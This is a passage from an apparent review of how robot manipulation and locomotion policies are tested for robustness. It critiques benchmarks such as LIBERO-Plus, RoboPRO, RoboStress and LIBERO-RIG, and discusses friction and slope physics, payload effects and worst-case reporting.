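A full list of conditions and outcomes also makes errors easier to find. Fei and colleagues list 2,293 variants for the Spatial suite, but two later papers that tested new policies on the benchmark, *RoboSeed* (2026) and *E0.5* (2026), each ran 2,402. All three papers give the same overall total of 10,030. *RoboSeed* also reports duplicates in its own records for 101 tasks, three of them with conflicting success labels. Depending on which labels are used, its overall success rate is between 80.01% and 80.04%,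 a range that could be calculated only from the individual records. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another benchmark built on LIBERO, includes an audit that checks for such errors and confirms that the original success checker ran unchanged.

Finally, each family's result should appear next to the nominal rate. In the first round of tests by Fei and colleagues, image noise lowered π0-fast's success rate by 9.7 points, from 85.5% to 75.8%, and π0's by 14.8 points, from 94.2% to 79.4%. Without the nominal rates, π0-fast would appear to be the policy more affected by noise. Engineers working on π0-fast would gain more by fixing the failures that happen without noise than by making it more robust to noise.

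### Difficulty levels that depend on other models

LIBERO-Plus also sorts all its variants into five difficulty levels, based on model performance rather than a physical scale. Fei and colleagues ran four reference models, OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA, and counted how many solved each variant. Level 1 contains the variants that all four solved, level 2 those that three solved, and so on to level 5, which contains those that none solved.

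This definition fixes the reference models' average result in advance. If k of the four models solve a variant, their average success rate on it is k/4, so across the five levels they average 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% in every family, whatever the evaluator changed. The downward curves that Fei and colleagues plot for these models therefore result mostly from the sorting, and do not measure how performance declines as a camera turns or a light changes colour.

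The levels also depend heavily on the weakest reference model. UniVLA solved only 1.8% of the 1,599 camera variants, so at most about 29 of them can be in level 1. A slight camera movement that the other three models handle easily will usually be in level 2 or higher because UniVLA fails on it. Replacing UniVLA with a model that handles new viewpoints better would move many of the same scenes to easier levels.

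Readers can easily mistake these levels for physical severity. Fei and colleagues themselves write in the caption that the curves show performance as the "intensity" of the perturbations increases, and *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) uses the levels to show how its policy behaves "as each perturbation becomes more severe". The labels add to the confusion because L1 to L5 also stand for the physical strengths of blur and fog in the same benchmark.

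Sorting variants by model failure separates hard cases from easy ones, and a new policy that solves level 5 variants can do something that none of the four reference models could. But the sorting becomes less useful as policies improve. OpenVLA-OFT solved 69.6% of the variants in 2025, while *E0.5* reports 88.8%, including 83.7% with new starting poses and 84.4% with new camera positions. The failures of four older models are becoming a poor guide to what is hard for a current one. An operator could also never use the levels to find out how many degrees a camera may turn before the robot becomes unreliable, which is the purpose of a severity scale.

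### Why lighting, language and layout can mislead

Lighting appears to be one of the least harmful perturbation families in LIBERO-Plus. It lowered several models' success rates by only about 10 points, so Fei and colleagues investigated why the drop was so small. Replacing every camera image with a black frame brought success close to zero, which confirmed that the policies needed visual input. When the researchers blacked out only the third-person view and left the wrist camera working, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials.

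Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist camera protects these policies from changes in lighting, which mainly affect the wider view. Other results support this. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have no wrist view, lost 50 to 72 points under changed lighting, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained without the wrist camera lost 27 points, compared with 11 for the usual version. The blackout test, however, measures how much a policy can do from the wrist view alone, not how much bad lighting degrades the wrist image. A good lighting result is therefore a reason to trust a robot with a working wrist camera under the lights tested, but not a robot whose wrist camera is dirty or one in a room so dark that neither camera sees much.

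A small drop under rewritten instructions can mean that a policy largely ignores them. Rewriting the instructions lowered the ten models' success by an average of 25.3 points, the second smallest drop of the seven families, and OpenVLA-OFT's by only 15.6. Fei and colleagues then gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success barely changed on LIBERO-Object, though it fell substantially on LIBERO-Long. In another test, they kept the scene but asked for a different object in it and changed the goal to match, and success fell almost to zero. When told to pick up the butter, for instance, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

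OpenVLA-OFT had apparently learned to recognise the task from the scene. A policy like that will score well on any rewording, because its actions depend little on the words. To detect this, an evaluator needs a condition in which the correct action changes with the instruction, as well as conditions in which it stays the same.

A single success rate for the layout family is misleading because it combines two causes. Fei and colleagues split the family into scenes with extra objects and scenes where the target had moved. For π0, π0-fast, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, extra objects reduced success only slightly, but moving the target reduced it a lot. An engineer who saw only the layout rate might spend weeks collecting demonstrations in cluttered scenes when the policy needed demonstrations with targets in new places.

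### RoboPRO adds clutter and collisions

The extra objects in LIBERO-Plus mostly test whether a policy gets distracted. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) puts objects where the arm has to avoid them. Its 80 tasks are for a simulated two-armed robot in an office, a study and two kitchens. In cluttered scenes, 6 to 15 obstacles stand in the space that the arm passed through in a demonstration. A collision-avoiding motion planner produced 100 demonstrations per task in such scenes, which is good evidence that the tasks remain possible.

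Li and colleagues also measure how often a policy succeeds without a collision. They count a collision when any object other than the target moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians, or when the robot keeps pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons. A robot that knocks over a bottle while putting an apple on a plate would pass an ordinary success test but fail this one.

| Policy | Success, clean scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Collision-free success, clean | Collision-free success, cluttered |
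|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 61% | 66% | 48% |
| π0 | 60% | 47% | 56% | 33% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 47% | 28% |

Clutter lowered ordinary success by 9 to 13 points and collision-free success by 18 to 23 points. Reporting only ordinary success would have understated the effect of clutter by about half, even in a table with a row for every family.

The benchmark measures clutter by the number of obstacles, which an operator can count. With six obstacles, π0.5's collision-free success was 16 points lower than in clean scenes, and adding more made little further difference. The result also suggests training in cluttered scenes as a remedy. On twelve tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 23.8% of cluttered trials after training on 8,000 demonstrations in clean scenes, and in 55.4% after training on the same number in cluttered ones. Its success in clean scenes was only 4.5 points lower with the cluttered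 training data.

Li and colleagues tested 13 further perturbations in three groups on the same twelve tasks. Averaged over all 13, success fell by 2 points for each policy. But success fell by 6 to 8 points when the instructions were reworded, barely changed with new objects and surfaces, and rose by 3 to 4 points with visual changes. Li and colleagues attribute the rise partly to chance.

These results seem to contradict LIBERO-Plus, where image changes did far more damage than wording changes. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. RoboPRO's visual group contains lighting, blur and image shifts of up to 5 pixels, but no new camera positions, which were among the most damaging changes in LIBERO-Plus. Its blur has a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of the weakest Gaussian blur in LIBERO-Plus. RoboPRO also has 20 tasks sharing each room, so a policy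 needs the instruction to know which task to do. Neither benchmark supports a general claim that VLAs are robust to language or to visual change.

### Do the boundaries between families matter?

A sceptic might object that the families are arbitrary, so a table of results by family is no more objective than an average with arbitrary weights. Benchmarks do group perturbations differently. LIBERO-Plus treats lighting and blur as separate families, but RoboPRO puts them in one visual group. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) also groups lighting, blur and contrast together, because a simple image transformation can imitate all of them.

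In LIBERO-Plus, UniVLA succeeded in 69.0% of lighting variants and 21.2% of noise variants. Pooling the two families would give 41%, which is far from both rates. An operator who saw only that figure would think UniVLA was mediocre with poor images, when it is fairly good under odd lighting and usually fails with a blurred lens. Pooling would do little harm for π0, which succeeded in 85.0% of lighting variants and 79.0% of noise variants.

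A family that merged lighting and noise would still rank policies reasonably well, since the two rates have a correlation of about 0.83 across the ten existing policies that Fei and colleagues tested. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for visual changes in physical trials. They sorted perturbations by whether they change what the robot sees, what the instruction means or how the robot has to move, then compared results across models. Types of visual change had an average correlation of 0.84 with each other. Types of change to the instruction's meaning had an average correlation of −0.07, even though they seem just as natural a group. Gao and colleagues suggest that rephrasing a command and knowing an object's properties require different kinds of reasoning. With so few models, these correlations are rough, but they suggest that one "language" row is a riskier summary than one "visual"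 row.

Wang and colleagues found the same problem between two benchmarks. The six policies in their study averaged 84.3% on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus and 70.9% on those in LIBERO-Para, a benchmark devoted to paraphrases. Cosmos Policy ranked second on the LIBERO-Plus instructions and fifth on the LIBERO-Para ones. Both sets are meant to measure sensitivity to instructions, so a reader who saw only the label "language" would not know which result to expect.

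No list of families is uniquely correct, but some groupings are more useful than others. Bad lighting and blurred images belong in separate families because an operator would fix the first with a lamp and the second by cleaning or replacing the camera. Publishing the outcome of each variant also lets readers regroup the results, which they can't do with only an average weighted by somebody else. *RoboSeed* regrouped its own individual results into families in this way.

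Leaving out a perturbation is harder to fix than grouping perturbations badly, because readers can't regroup trials that nobody ran. None of the seven LIBERO-Plus families changes friction or payload. Gao and colleagues' taxonomy includes changes in an object's mass or a surface's friction, but the benchmark they built from it on a public robot dataset covers 13 of the taxonomy's 22 types of change and doesn't include mass or friction.

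## Test families for friction, slope, payload and worn hardware

Cui and colleagues checked what five robustness benchmarks for robot arms vary in their published tests and found that only The Colosseum changes the mass or friction of objects.

A benchmark that changes only the camera image will miss latent faults such as a weakened motor or a slippery floor. Training on altered images doesn't prepare a policy for these faults either. Extra training on LIBERO-Plus's perturbations did not improve OpenVLA-OFT's performance under faults that left the image unchanged.

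Outside a simulator, a slippery patch is sometimes visible in the camera image. In *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a box, a bottle, a phone and a water spill in front of a walking humanoid. All four were visible in the colour image. In the height map that many walking robots rely on, the box was clear, the bottle looked like noise, and the phone and the spill didn't show up. A simulator that lowers friction without changing the floor's appearance therefore removes a cue that a robot with a colour camera might have used, though this makes no difference to a robot that senses only its own joints.

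### Slip, slope and load in numbers

Gravity pulls a body of mass m down an incline of angle θ with a force of mg sin θ, and presses it against the surface with a force of mg cos θ. Friction can resist at most μ times the pressing force, where μ is the friction coefficient. The body slips when

mg sin θ > μmg cos θ, or tan θ > μ

A robot therefore needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.27 to stand still on a 15° ramp, 0.58 on a 30° slope and 0.73 on a 36° slope. The stair tiles on which Wu and colleagues tested their four-legged robots had a coefficient of 0.38, so a robot could stand still on a ramp made of them only up to about 21°.

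A walking robot needs more grip than a standing one, because it also pushes off and brakes. To speed up while climbing, or slow down while descending, at a rate a, it needs

μ ≥ tan θ + a/(g cos θ)

Accelerating at 1 m/s² on the 15° ramp raises the required friction coefficient from 0.27 to 0.37. A foot can also tilt steeply on stairs with level treads. *TACT-ful* (Ly, Dang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sole resting across the edge of a step tilts and so loses grip. By its formula, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, a 25 cm sole loses all grip when the height of the ground under it differs by 15 cm, which is less than the height of many stair risers.

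A rigid load over the feet doesn't make a robot slip sooner on a slope, because the added weight increases the downhill pull and the force pressing the feet down in the same proportion. However, the motors have to hold the load up, and it can tip the robot over.

A load affects an arm through the torque, or turning force, it adds at each joint. A load of mass m held at a distance r from a joint adds a torque of mgr when the arm is horizontal, so one kilogram held 0.7 m out adds about 6.9 N·m. With the arm angled 45° downward, the same kilogram adds 4.9 N·m. The error that a load causes therefore changes as the arm moves, and a test that shifts every command by a fixed amount can't reproduce this.

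### Rapid Motor Adaptation and its pooled success rate

In 2021, Kumar and colleagues tested Rapid Motor Adaptation, their method for four-legged robots, in simulation. Friction ran from 0.04 to 6.0, payload from 0 to 7 kg and motor strength from 88% to 122% of normal. Each range was slightly wider than in training, where friction ran from 0.05 to 4.5 and payload went up to 6 kg. They trained the policy three times and ran 1,000 trials with each version.

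The policy succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained on the same variation but with no way of estimating the conditions, and 76.2% for one that received the true values. These figures support the claim that estimating the conditions helps, but an operator can't use them to judge whether the robot copes with a slippery floor. The simulator redrew the conditions with a 1% chance at every step, or about ten times in a full-length trial, so the robot could go through several combinations of friction and load before a fall. Slippery floors may also have been rare. If the draws were uniform, only 6% of them had a friction coefficient below 0.4, and 84% were above 1.

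The physical tests did separate the factors. The robot carried weights for three metres, walked up a 6° incline and crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic over its feet. Kumar and colleagues ran five trials per method, but only two when a method failed badly enough to risk damaging the hardware. With their policy, the robot carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. With the manufacturer's controller, it began to sag and fall from 8 kg. When the policy ran without its estimating network, the robot stopped moving forward above 8 kg but rarely fell. Counting only falls would have made that version look robust to payload, so a payload test for a walking robot should also measure the distance covered.

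The other two physical tests are harder to place on a scale. Standing on a 6° incline requires a friction coefficient of only about 0.11, so success there is weak evidence about steep ground. The policy succeeded in 90% of runs on the oil. Five trials can't produce that rate, so there were presumably more. Kumar and colleagues describe the patch by its materials but give no friction coefficient, so an operator can't compare it with a wet kitchen floor.

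### How steep a slope can a humanoid climb?

By 2026, researchers were testing slope as a separate family, with severity measured by angle. In *Physics-Guided Biomechanical Gait Adaptation for Humanoid Locomotion on Extreme Sloped Terrains*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained HumoSlope, a policy that uses no camera, for the Unitree G1 humanoid. They tested it in simulation on a 35 m track of climbs, descents and flat stretches, with smooth, wavy, banked, rough and striped surfaces. A trial succeeded if the robot covered 31.5 m within 140 seconds.

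They set the floor's friction in relation to the slope, at μ = tan θ + 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, which is a sensible way to keep one factor from masking the other. With a fixed coefficient of 0.5, every trial on a 30° slope would fail because no robot could stand there. By the formula above, a margin of 0.3 lets the robot accelerate at up to 2.9 m/s² on flat ground and 2.5 m/s² up a 30° slope before it slips, so the difficulty from friction stays roughly constant as the track gets steeper. However, the steep tests all take place on grippy ground, with coefficients of 0.88, 1.18 and 1.48 at 30°.

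| Policy | Success, 20° track | Success, 30° track | Steepest slope in a separate sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumoSlope | 100% | 77.1% | 36° |
| Gallant (uses depth sensing) | 78.9% | 0% | 31° |
| FastTD3 | 77.3% | 0% | 35° |
| Unitree RL Lab | 37.5% | 0% | 25° |

HumoSlope is clearly the best of the four on steep tracks. The last column, which gives each policy's limit in the sweep, is much less informative. FastTD3's limit was 35°, one degree below HumoSlope's, yet it failed every trial on the 30° track and covered 2 m on average. Chen and colleagues don't give the pass mark for the sweep, but whatever it was, a specification sheet that listed only "maximum slope" would make the two policies look almost the same, although only HumoSlope could cross a rough hillside.

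The success rates are also averages over the three friction settings. If HumoSlope always succeeded at the two higher settings, it could have succeeded in only 31% of trials at the lowest and still averaged 77.1%. Chen and colleagues ran trials at each setting, so they could have published all three rates for the 30° track without running more.

Success rates also don't show how a robot gets up a slope. In a separate set of runs at 20°, a policy that had finished only the first of two training stages succeeded in every trial, while the fully trained policy succeeded in 98.2%. With the partly trained policy, however, the robot walked in a deep crouch, with its centre of mass 13 cm lower, and took 68 seconds instead of 54. Outdoors, the robot walked on six surfaces with the fully trained policy, including wet asphalt and a grass slope averaging 32.1°. Chen and colleagues report no counts of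 outdoor trials, so this shows that the robot can climb such a slope but not how often it would fall.

### Loads and pushes on a humanoid

A payload's effect on a humanoid depends on where the robot carries it. A load at the pelvis mostly presses down. Ten kilograms held half a metre in front adds a torque of about 49 N·m that tips the trunk forward, and it also shifts the robot's centre of mass. Ly and colleagues model a walking robot as an inverted pendulum, in which such a shift grows exponentially during a step. With their values for body height and step time, it grows more than fourfold before the next foot lands.

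They trained a policy to yield slightly to both kinds of simulated pull, then compared it on uneven terrain with a baseline policy that used a depth camera but lacked their additions.

| Load | Ly and colleagues' policy | Baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard terrain) | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| 15 kg at the pelvis | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| 20 kg at the pelvis | about 37% | about 35% | 2 points |
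| 10 kg at the wrist | 65% | 50% | 15 points |

Ly and colleagues interpret the load results as evidence that their compliance training works up to about 15 kg. The top row makes that doubtful. If the terrain was the same in all four rows, their policy already led the baseline by 18 points with no load, and every load narrowed the lead. Under 15 kg, their policy lost 20 points and the baseline lost 14. The two policies also choose footholds differently, which alone could account for the whole advantage. A fair test of the compliance training would compare two policies that differ only in that training.

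The rows also can't show whether a load at the wrist is harder to carry than one at the pelvis, because the weights differ. On hardware, the robot carried a 20 kg backpack and a 7 kg tray, but only in demonstrations.

Yao and colleagues sort the perturbations for their humanoid into groups that include dynamics, payload, outside disturbances and noise in the robot's readings of its own body. At full strength, the dynamics group varies floor friction from 0.4 to 1.0, the stiffness and damping of the joint controllers by 15%, and motor strength by 10%. The payload group changes the robot's mass by up to 2 kg and shifts its centre of mass by up to 5 cm. The outside disturbances include a shove every three to seven seconds that changes the robot's speed by up to 0.8 m/s, and a steady force of up to 5 N, about the weight of half a kilogram.

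These published ranges show that two tests with the same name can differ widely. The payload is 2 kg for Yao and colleagues and up to 20 kg for Ly and colleagues. In the dynamics group, a single success rate would combine results for slippery floors, which an operator can cover with a mat, and weak motors, which have to go back to the workshop.

### RoboStress puts the faults inside the joints

The most detailed mechanical tests for arms come from RoboStress, a set of simulated LIBERO tasks in which the arm doesn't move quite as commanded. In *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) built it because earlier tests of this kind added random noise to the commands for the hand, whereas real errors depend on the arm's pose and recent motion. The same fault also affects the hand differently depending on which joint has it.

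They model four faults. The sizes below are for the four joints nearest the base, except the range for gravity error, which covers all seven.

| Fault | What happens | Where it enters | Normal size | Full severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint friction | The joint resists turning, most of all near standstill | Torque | 3.5 N·m to start moving | 7.0 N·m |
| Gravity-compensation error | The controller misjudges the torque needed to hold the arm up | Torque | 5–10% of that torque | 20–40% |
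| Backlash | Play in the gears lets the motor turn without moving the arm | Joint angle | 0.05° either way | 0.75° either way |
| Compliance | The joint gives under load like a spring | Joint angle | Stiffness of 6,000 N·m per radian | 1,200 N·m per radian |

Friction here means friction inside the joint. RoboStress doesn't make the objects or the table more slippery, so a good result doesn't show whether a policy can hold an oily bottle.

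The policy outputs a small change in the hand's position and angle 20 times a second. A controller turns this into a torque for each joint and updates the torques every 2 milliseconds. RoboStress adds friction and gravity error to those torques, then adds backlash and compliance to the joint angles just before the simulator computes how the arm moves. The next camera images and joint readings come from the resulting state, so they show where the arm actually went and the policy can try to correct the error.

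The friction torque on a joint turning at speed v is

−sgn(v)[F_c + (F_s − F_c)e^(−(v/v_s)²)] − σv

F_s is the friction a joint must overcome to start moving, and F_c is the lower friction once it is moving. The speed v_s sets how quickly friction falls from F_s to F_c as the joint speeds up, and σ adds drag that grows with speed. Because friction is highest near standstill, it interferes most with small, slow corrections, such as lining up a gripper with a bowl.

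Gravity error is a fraction of the torque that gravity exerts on the arm in its current pose, so it changes with the pose. Backlash depends on the joint's earlier motion, because when a joint reverses, its motor must cross the whole gap before the arm follows. At full severity the gap is 1.5°, or 1.8 cm at a hand 0.7 m from the joint. Compliance is modelled as a damped spring, so a sudden load can make the arm overshoot and oscillate before it settles. After the arm settles, a one-kilogram load, which exerts a torque of 6.9 N·m, lowers the hand by about 0.8 mm at normal stiffness and 4 mm at full severity.

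### Seven scenarios and what they bundle

A worn gearbox tends to be both loose and sticky, so Lee and colleagues combined the faults into seven scenarios. Faults that a scenario didn't raise stayed at their normal size. They ran π0.5 and π0 through 2,400 trials per scenario, with 20 trials on each of the 40 LIBERO tasks for each of three random seeds.

| Scenario | Faults raised | When | π0.5 | π0 |
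|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | All four switched off | – | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Heavy payload | Gravity error, compliance | While gripping | 44.1% | 42.3% |
| Thermal drift, friction | Friction | Growing during the trial | 54.1% | 46.1% |
| Thermal drift, backlash | Backlash | Growing during the trial | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Aged transmission | Friction, backlash | Throughout | 33.2% | 26.8% |
| Aged joints, all seven | Friction, backlash, compliance | Throughout | 29.5% | 23.0% |
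| Aged joints, shoulder | The same, in three joints | Throughout | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Aged joint, elbow | The same, in one joint | Throughout | 55.6% | 43.9% |
| Mean of the seven scenarios | | | 49.1% | 41.7% |

Two policies that are close to perfect on ordinary LIBERO fail about half the time or more once the arm no longer executes commands precisely. π0.5 averages 49.1% success, but its scenarios range from 29.5% to 83.4%, so the mean describes none of them well. Training with artificial disturbances didn't fix the problem for π0. A version trained with random noise on the hand commands averaged 39.8%, and one trained against small disturbances chosen to do the most harm averaged 38.8%, both slightly below the original.

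The scenarios resemble what happens to a deployed arm, so an operator with a ten-year-old arm can look up the row that fits it best. To help engineers decide what to repair, Lee and colleagues also ran π0 with one fault at a time at full severity and the other three off. It succeeded in 74.1% of trials with compliance, 68.0% with backlash, 36.8% with friction and 21.1% with gravity error. Friction therefore probably causes most of the performance loss in the aged transmission, and new lubricant might help more than tighter gears.

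The effect of a scenario isn't simply the sum of its single-fault effects, however. The heavy payload scenario combines two faults, yet π0 succeeds twice as often in it as under gravity error alone. This is almost certainly because of timing. The payload acts only while the gripper holds something, whereas the gravity error in the single-fault test also disturbs the approach to the object. Evaluators who publish a bundled scenario need to report when each fault is active, as Lee and colleagues do, and ideally include a run with each fault removed in turn.

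### A severity scale that starts too late

Lee and colleagues also ran each scenario at five severity levels, defined by physical settings rather than by other models' failures. They tested π0.5 with and without a correction method they had developed. With the correction, success fell from 84.3% at level 1 to 56.8% at level 5 under heavy payload, but only from 65.2% to 60.5% under growing friction. They call the two thermal drift scenarios the least sensitive.

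For friction, that description is misleading. The same policy succeeded in 95.8% of trials with all faults off, so its success rate had fallen 31 points by level 1 and fell only 5 more by level 5. The normal faults can't explain the early loss, because the policy still succeeded in 92.4% of trials at level 1 of the backlash scenario, where friction, gravity error and compliance all have their normal size. Most of the fall must therefore happen as joint friction rises from its normal value to 1.5 times that value, and the scale has no level in between. An operator deciding when to service an arm would want results in that range. Starting a scale close to normal and checking that the mildest level barely lowers the success rate would avoid the problem.

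The payload levels also don't correspond to known weights, because each one is set by multiplying the gravity error and dividing the stiffness. Lee and colleagues, however, replayed a pick-and-place motion on a physical arm carrying a bowl with 1 kg of weights, and could adjust the model until it reproduced the extra deviation after the grasp. Expressing each level as a load in kilograms at a stated reach would make the scale usable on a loading dock.

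Lee and colleagues' results suggest that measuring how far the arm strays from its commands cannot replace running trials, because the kind of motion error seems to affect success more than its size. They divided the size of the motion error by the size of the command. For π0, the aged transmission had the smallest error of the seven scenarios, at 38.7%, but the second-lowest success rate. Growing backlash produced a larger error, 46.1%, but π0 still succeeded in three trials out of four.

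### A new arm and a year-old arm

Lee and colleagues compared two AgileX Piper arms, one new and one with a year of use. They trained the policies separately for each arm and ran 25 trials on each of four tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 43% of trials on both arms, and π0 in 40% on the new arm and 38% on the old one. The motion errors were also similar, at 32.9% and 35.0%. A year of use made no detectable difference here, and even the new arm's motion differed considerably from what was commanded.

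The correction method measures the gap between commanded and actual motion, subtracts it from the command to get a better target, and trains a small add-on to the policy towards that target while the robot works. It raised success to between 71% and 76% on the two arms. So a large share of the original failures came from a problem that better commands could fix, rather than from, say, a failure to recognise the bowl.

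In simulation, the same method raised the mean over the seven scenarios by only 7.5 points for π0.5 and 2.5 for π0. The physical policies command joint angles, while the simulated ones command changes in the hand's position, which may explain part of the difference. The Piper arms' errors may also be steadier than the simulated faults and therefore easier to learn.

### LIBERO-RIG changes one thing at a time

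Unlike RoboStress, LIBERO-RIG applies only one fault per trial, so the cause of any drop in performance is clear. Its eleven families cover the cameras, the controller and how the robot is mounted, but not payload or friction. Cui and colleagues tested nine policies on them in a total of 881,500 trials. The results below are averages over the eight policies they tested on all four LIBERO suites.

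| Family | Setting at level 3 | Changes the image directly? | Success at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 20° around the scene, 1.2 times nearer or farther | Yes | 44.8% |
| Camera orientation | 10° | Yes | 59.6% |
| Position of the robot's base | 5 cm and 10° | Yes | 69.2% |
| Camera-to-arm calibration | Movements turned by 10° | No | 75.2% |
| Camera's field of view | 8° wider or narrower | Yes | 77.7% |
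| Control rate | 50 commands a second instead of 20 | No | 78.6% |
| Table height | 4 cm up or down | Yes | 84.6% |
| Gripper pads | 15% larger or smaller | Only in close-ups | 84.6% |
| Wrist-camera mount | 4° and 10 mm | Yes | 89.0% |
| Strength of movements | 20% too strong or too weak | No | 90.8% |
| Noise in the reported hand position | 10 mm and 2° | No | 93.1% |

Average success fell from 93.2% with no fault to 76.7% at level 3 and 50.9% at level 5. The camera families lowered success most at level 3, which seems to support the usual emphasis on vision, but the worst faults at levels 4 and 5 can't be detected by comparing images. At level 4, success was lowest (15.3%) when the control rate dropped to 5 commands a second. At level 5, it was lowest (27.9%) under a 25° calibration error. The levels aren't comparable across families, so this ranking depends partly on how Cui and colleagues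 set each scale.

They checked that the tasks remained possible. For the calibration error, they replayed human demonstrations with the commands rotated back by the angle of the error. These replays succeeded about as often as replays with no fault, so a controller that knew about the error could do the tasks. In the camera families, 5% of trials hid an object that mattered to the goal. They published a list of those trials and kept them in the score. They had initially planned to drop every condition that a scripted controller couldn't solve. That would have been a mistake, because at least one learned policy could solve nearly all of those conditions, and dropping them would have made the scores look better.

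The slow control rate makes the arm overshoot. At 20 commands a second, the arm completes only about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrives, and the policies have learned to command larger movements than they need. At 5 a second, the arm completes about 64% of each requested movement, which carries it too far. In one replay of the same eight commands, the hand travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. OpenVLA-OFT kept only 10% of its normal success rate at the slow setting, but it kept 80% when Cui and colleagues gave it new images at the normal interval in seconds. An engineer with this problem should therefore shorten the time between images before retraining the policy.

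The form of a policy's commands may also affect how well it tolerates calibration errors. Most of the policies output a change from the current position, and a calibration error sends each change in a slightly wrong direction. X-VLA outputs a position in space, so it can keep closing the remaining gap. It succeeded in 96.8% of trials across the calibration levels, against 97.6% without a fault. Cui and colleagues note that X-VLA also differs in its training data, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

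They left out the most destructive fault they tried, a 400-millisecond delay on every command, which cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1% in a pilot. They excluded it because software around the policy can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle before planning the next move. That is fair if the aim is to compare policies, but an operator whose system lacks such software still needs the test.

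### Noise in the report and noise in the controller

The last row of the table covers only part of what happens when a position sensor wears out. With 10 mm of noise added only to the hand position reported to the policy, success was 93.1%, practically the same as without it. The controller, which moves the joints, still reads the true values, so the arm goes where the policy sends it. The policy also receives camera images that show the arm. Cui and colleagues replaced OpenVLA-OFT's position report entirely with false values on LIBERO-Spatial, and it still succeeded in 97% of trials, its normal rate.

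They then put the same noise into the controller's own estimate, with 100 trials at each strength.

| Noise in the hand position | In the report to the policy only | In the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98% |
| 10 mm | 97.2% | 89% |
| 20 mm | 96.0% | 47% |

At 20 mm, noise in the controller halves the success rate because the arm makes wrong movements that the policy has to correct. A faulty sensor in a real joint would usually feed both the policy and the controller, so the published test family understates the danger, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge.

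Policies also tolerate the noisy position report for different reasons. Two of the nine, NORA and MolmoAct, score exactly the same with and without the noise because their software never passes the position to the network. π0.5 receives the position but barely uses it. X-VLA does rely on it, because it needs the hand's location to choose a position in space. That design protects X-VLA from a badly calibrated camera, but at the harshest noise level its success fell from 97.6% to 77.7%, a drop that is not visible in the average over eight policies.

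## The case for reporting the worst condition

The operator of a delivery robot can't control whether the next ramp will be wet. A robot that handles nine surfaces but falls on the tenth will eventually meet the tenth and fall, however good its average is. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning, who train policies to withstand changes in the robot or its surroundings, therefore judge a policy by how it performs in its worst condition.

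For a policy π and a set of environments E, the worst-case performance is

W(π) = min J(π, e) over all e in E

where J(π, e) is the expected return, meaning the average total reward per trial in environment e. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, J is the success rate and W is the lowest success rate in any condition. It doesn't describe the worst single trial: a policy with W = 80% still fails one trial in five in its worst condition.

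Reporting the minimum avoids the argument about how to weight the conditions. The robot's expected success rate can't fall below W under any mix of conditions in E. The minimum would also have shown the regression in the first section's invented policy update, where the mean rose by a point but the lowest family's success rate fell from 80% to 62%.

However, the same rule would reject that update for an operator whose floors are wet 1% of the time, even though the new policy would raise that operator's job completion rate by about 7 percentage points. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) make the choice depend on how critical the application is and treat the worst case as the extreme option, in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*.

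### Searching a grid of masses and friction coefficients

Evaluators usually estimate the worst case on a uniform grid. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* used ten evenly spaced values of each parameter, such as friction or torso mass, which gave 10 settings for one parameter, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. It averaged the reward over 30 trials at each setting and reported the lowest average. Zouitine and colleagues built this kind of grid into RRLS as a default test, so that different labs can use the same settings.

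They then compared five training methods on simulated robots while varying three parameters. TD3 trains at one standard setting. Domain randomisation trains on random settings from the whole range. M2TD3, the method from the *Max-Min* paper, trains against its running estimate of the worst setting. RARL trains against an opponent that pushes the robot, and NR-MDP trains against one that alters the robot's commands.

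| Method | Ant, average | Ant, worst | HalfCheetah, average | HalfCheetah, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 7,501 | 20 | 6,170 | 2,211 |
| M2TD3 | 5,577 | 2,323 | 4,001 | 2,032 |
| RARL | 4,651 | 960 | 207 | −212 |
| NR-MDP | 4,198 | −745 | 1,389 | −819 |
| TD3 | 2,600 | −124 | 2,351 | −546 |

Ant is a four-legged robot and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner. The figures are rewards, mostly for moving forward, averaged over ten training runs. On Ant, domain randomisation has the best average by far, but its reward at the worst setting is almost zero. This is good evidence that an average can hide a near-total failure. The worst case alone can also mislead. On HalfCheetah, RARL's worst case was 334 higher than TD3's, but its average was 2,144 lower. Zouitine and colleagues comment that robust training can produce policies of little practical use.

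Worst-case scores also seem hard to reproduce. The M2TD3 team had reported a worst case of about 100 for M2TD3 on Ant, against 2,323 here, with the same three masses and ranges. The averages differed too, but only by a factor of about two.

A grid quickly requires many tests, since six parameters at ten values each make a million settings. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson instead used an evolutionary search, which tries a batch of settings and concentrates the next batch around the most damaging ones. They alternated between finding a policy's worst setting and training for it. With a simulated humanoid learning to stand up, the worst setting changed after retraining in six of ten runs. An evaluator therefore can't find the worst condition once and test only that condition after every update.

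### From Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning to Robust Gymnasium

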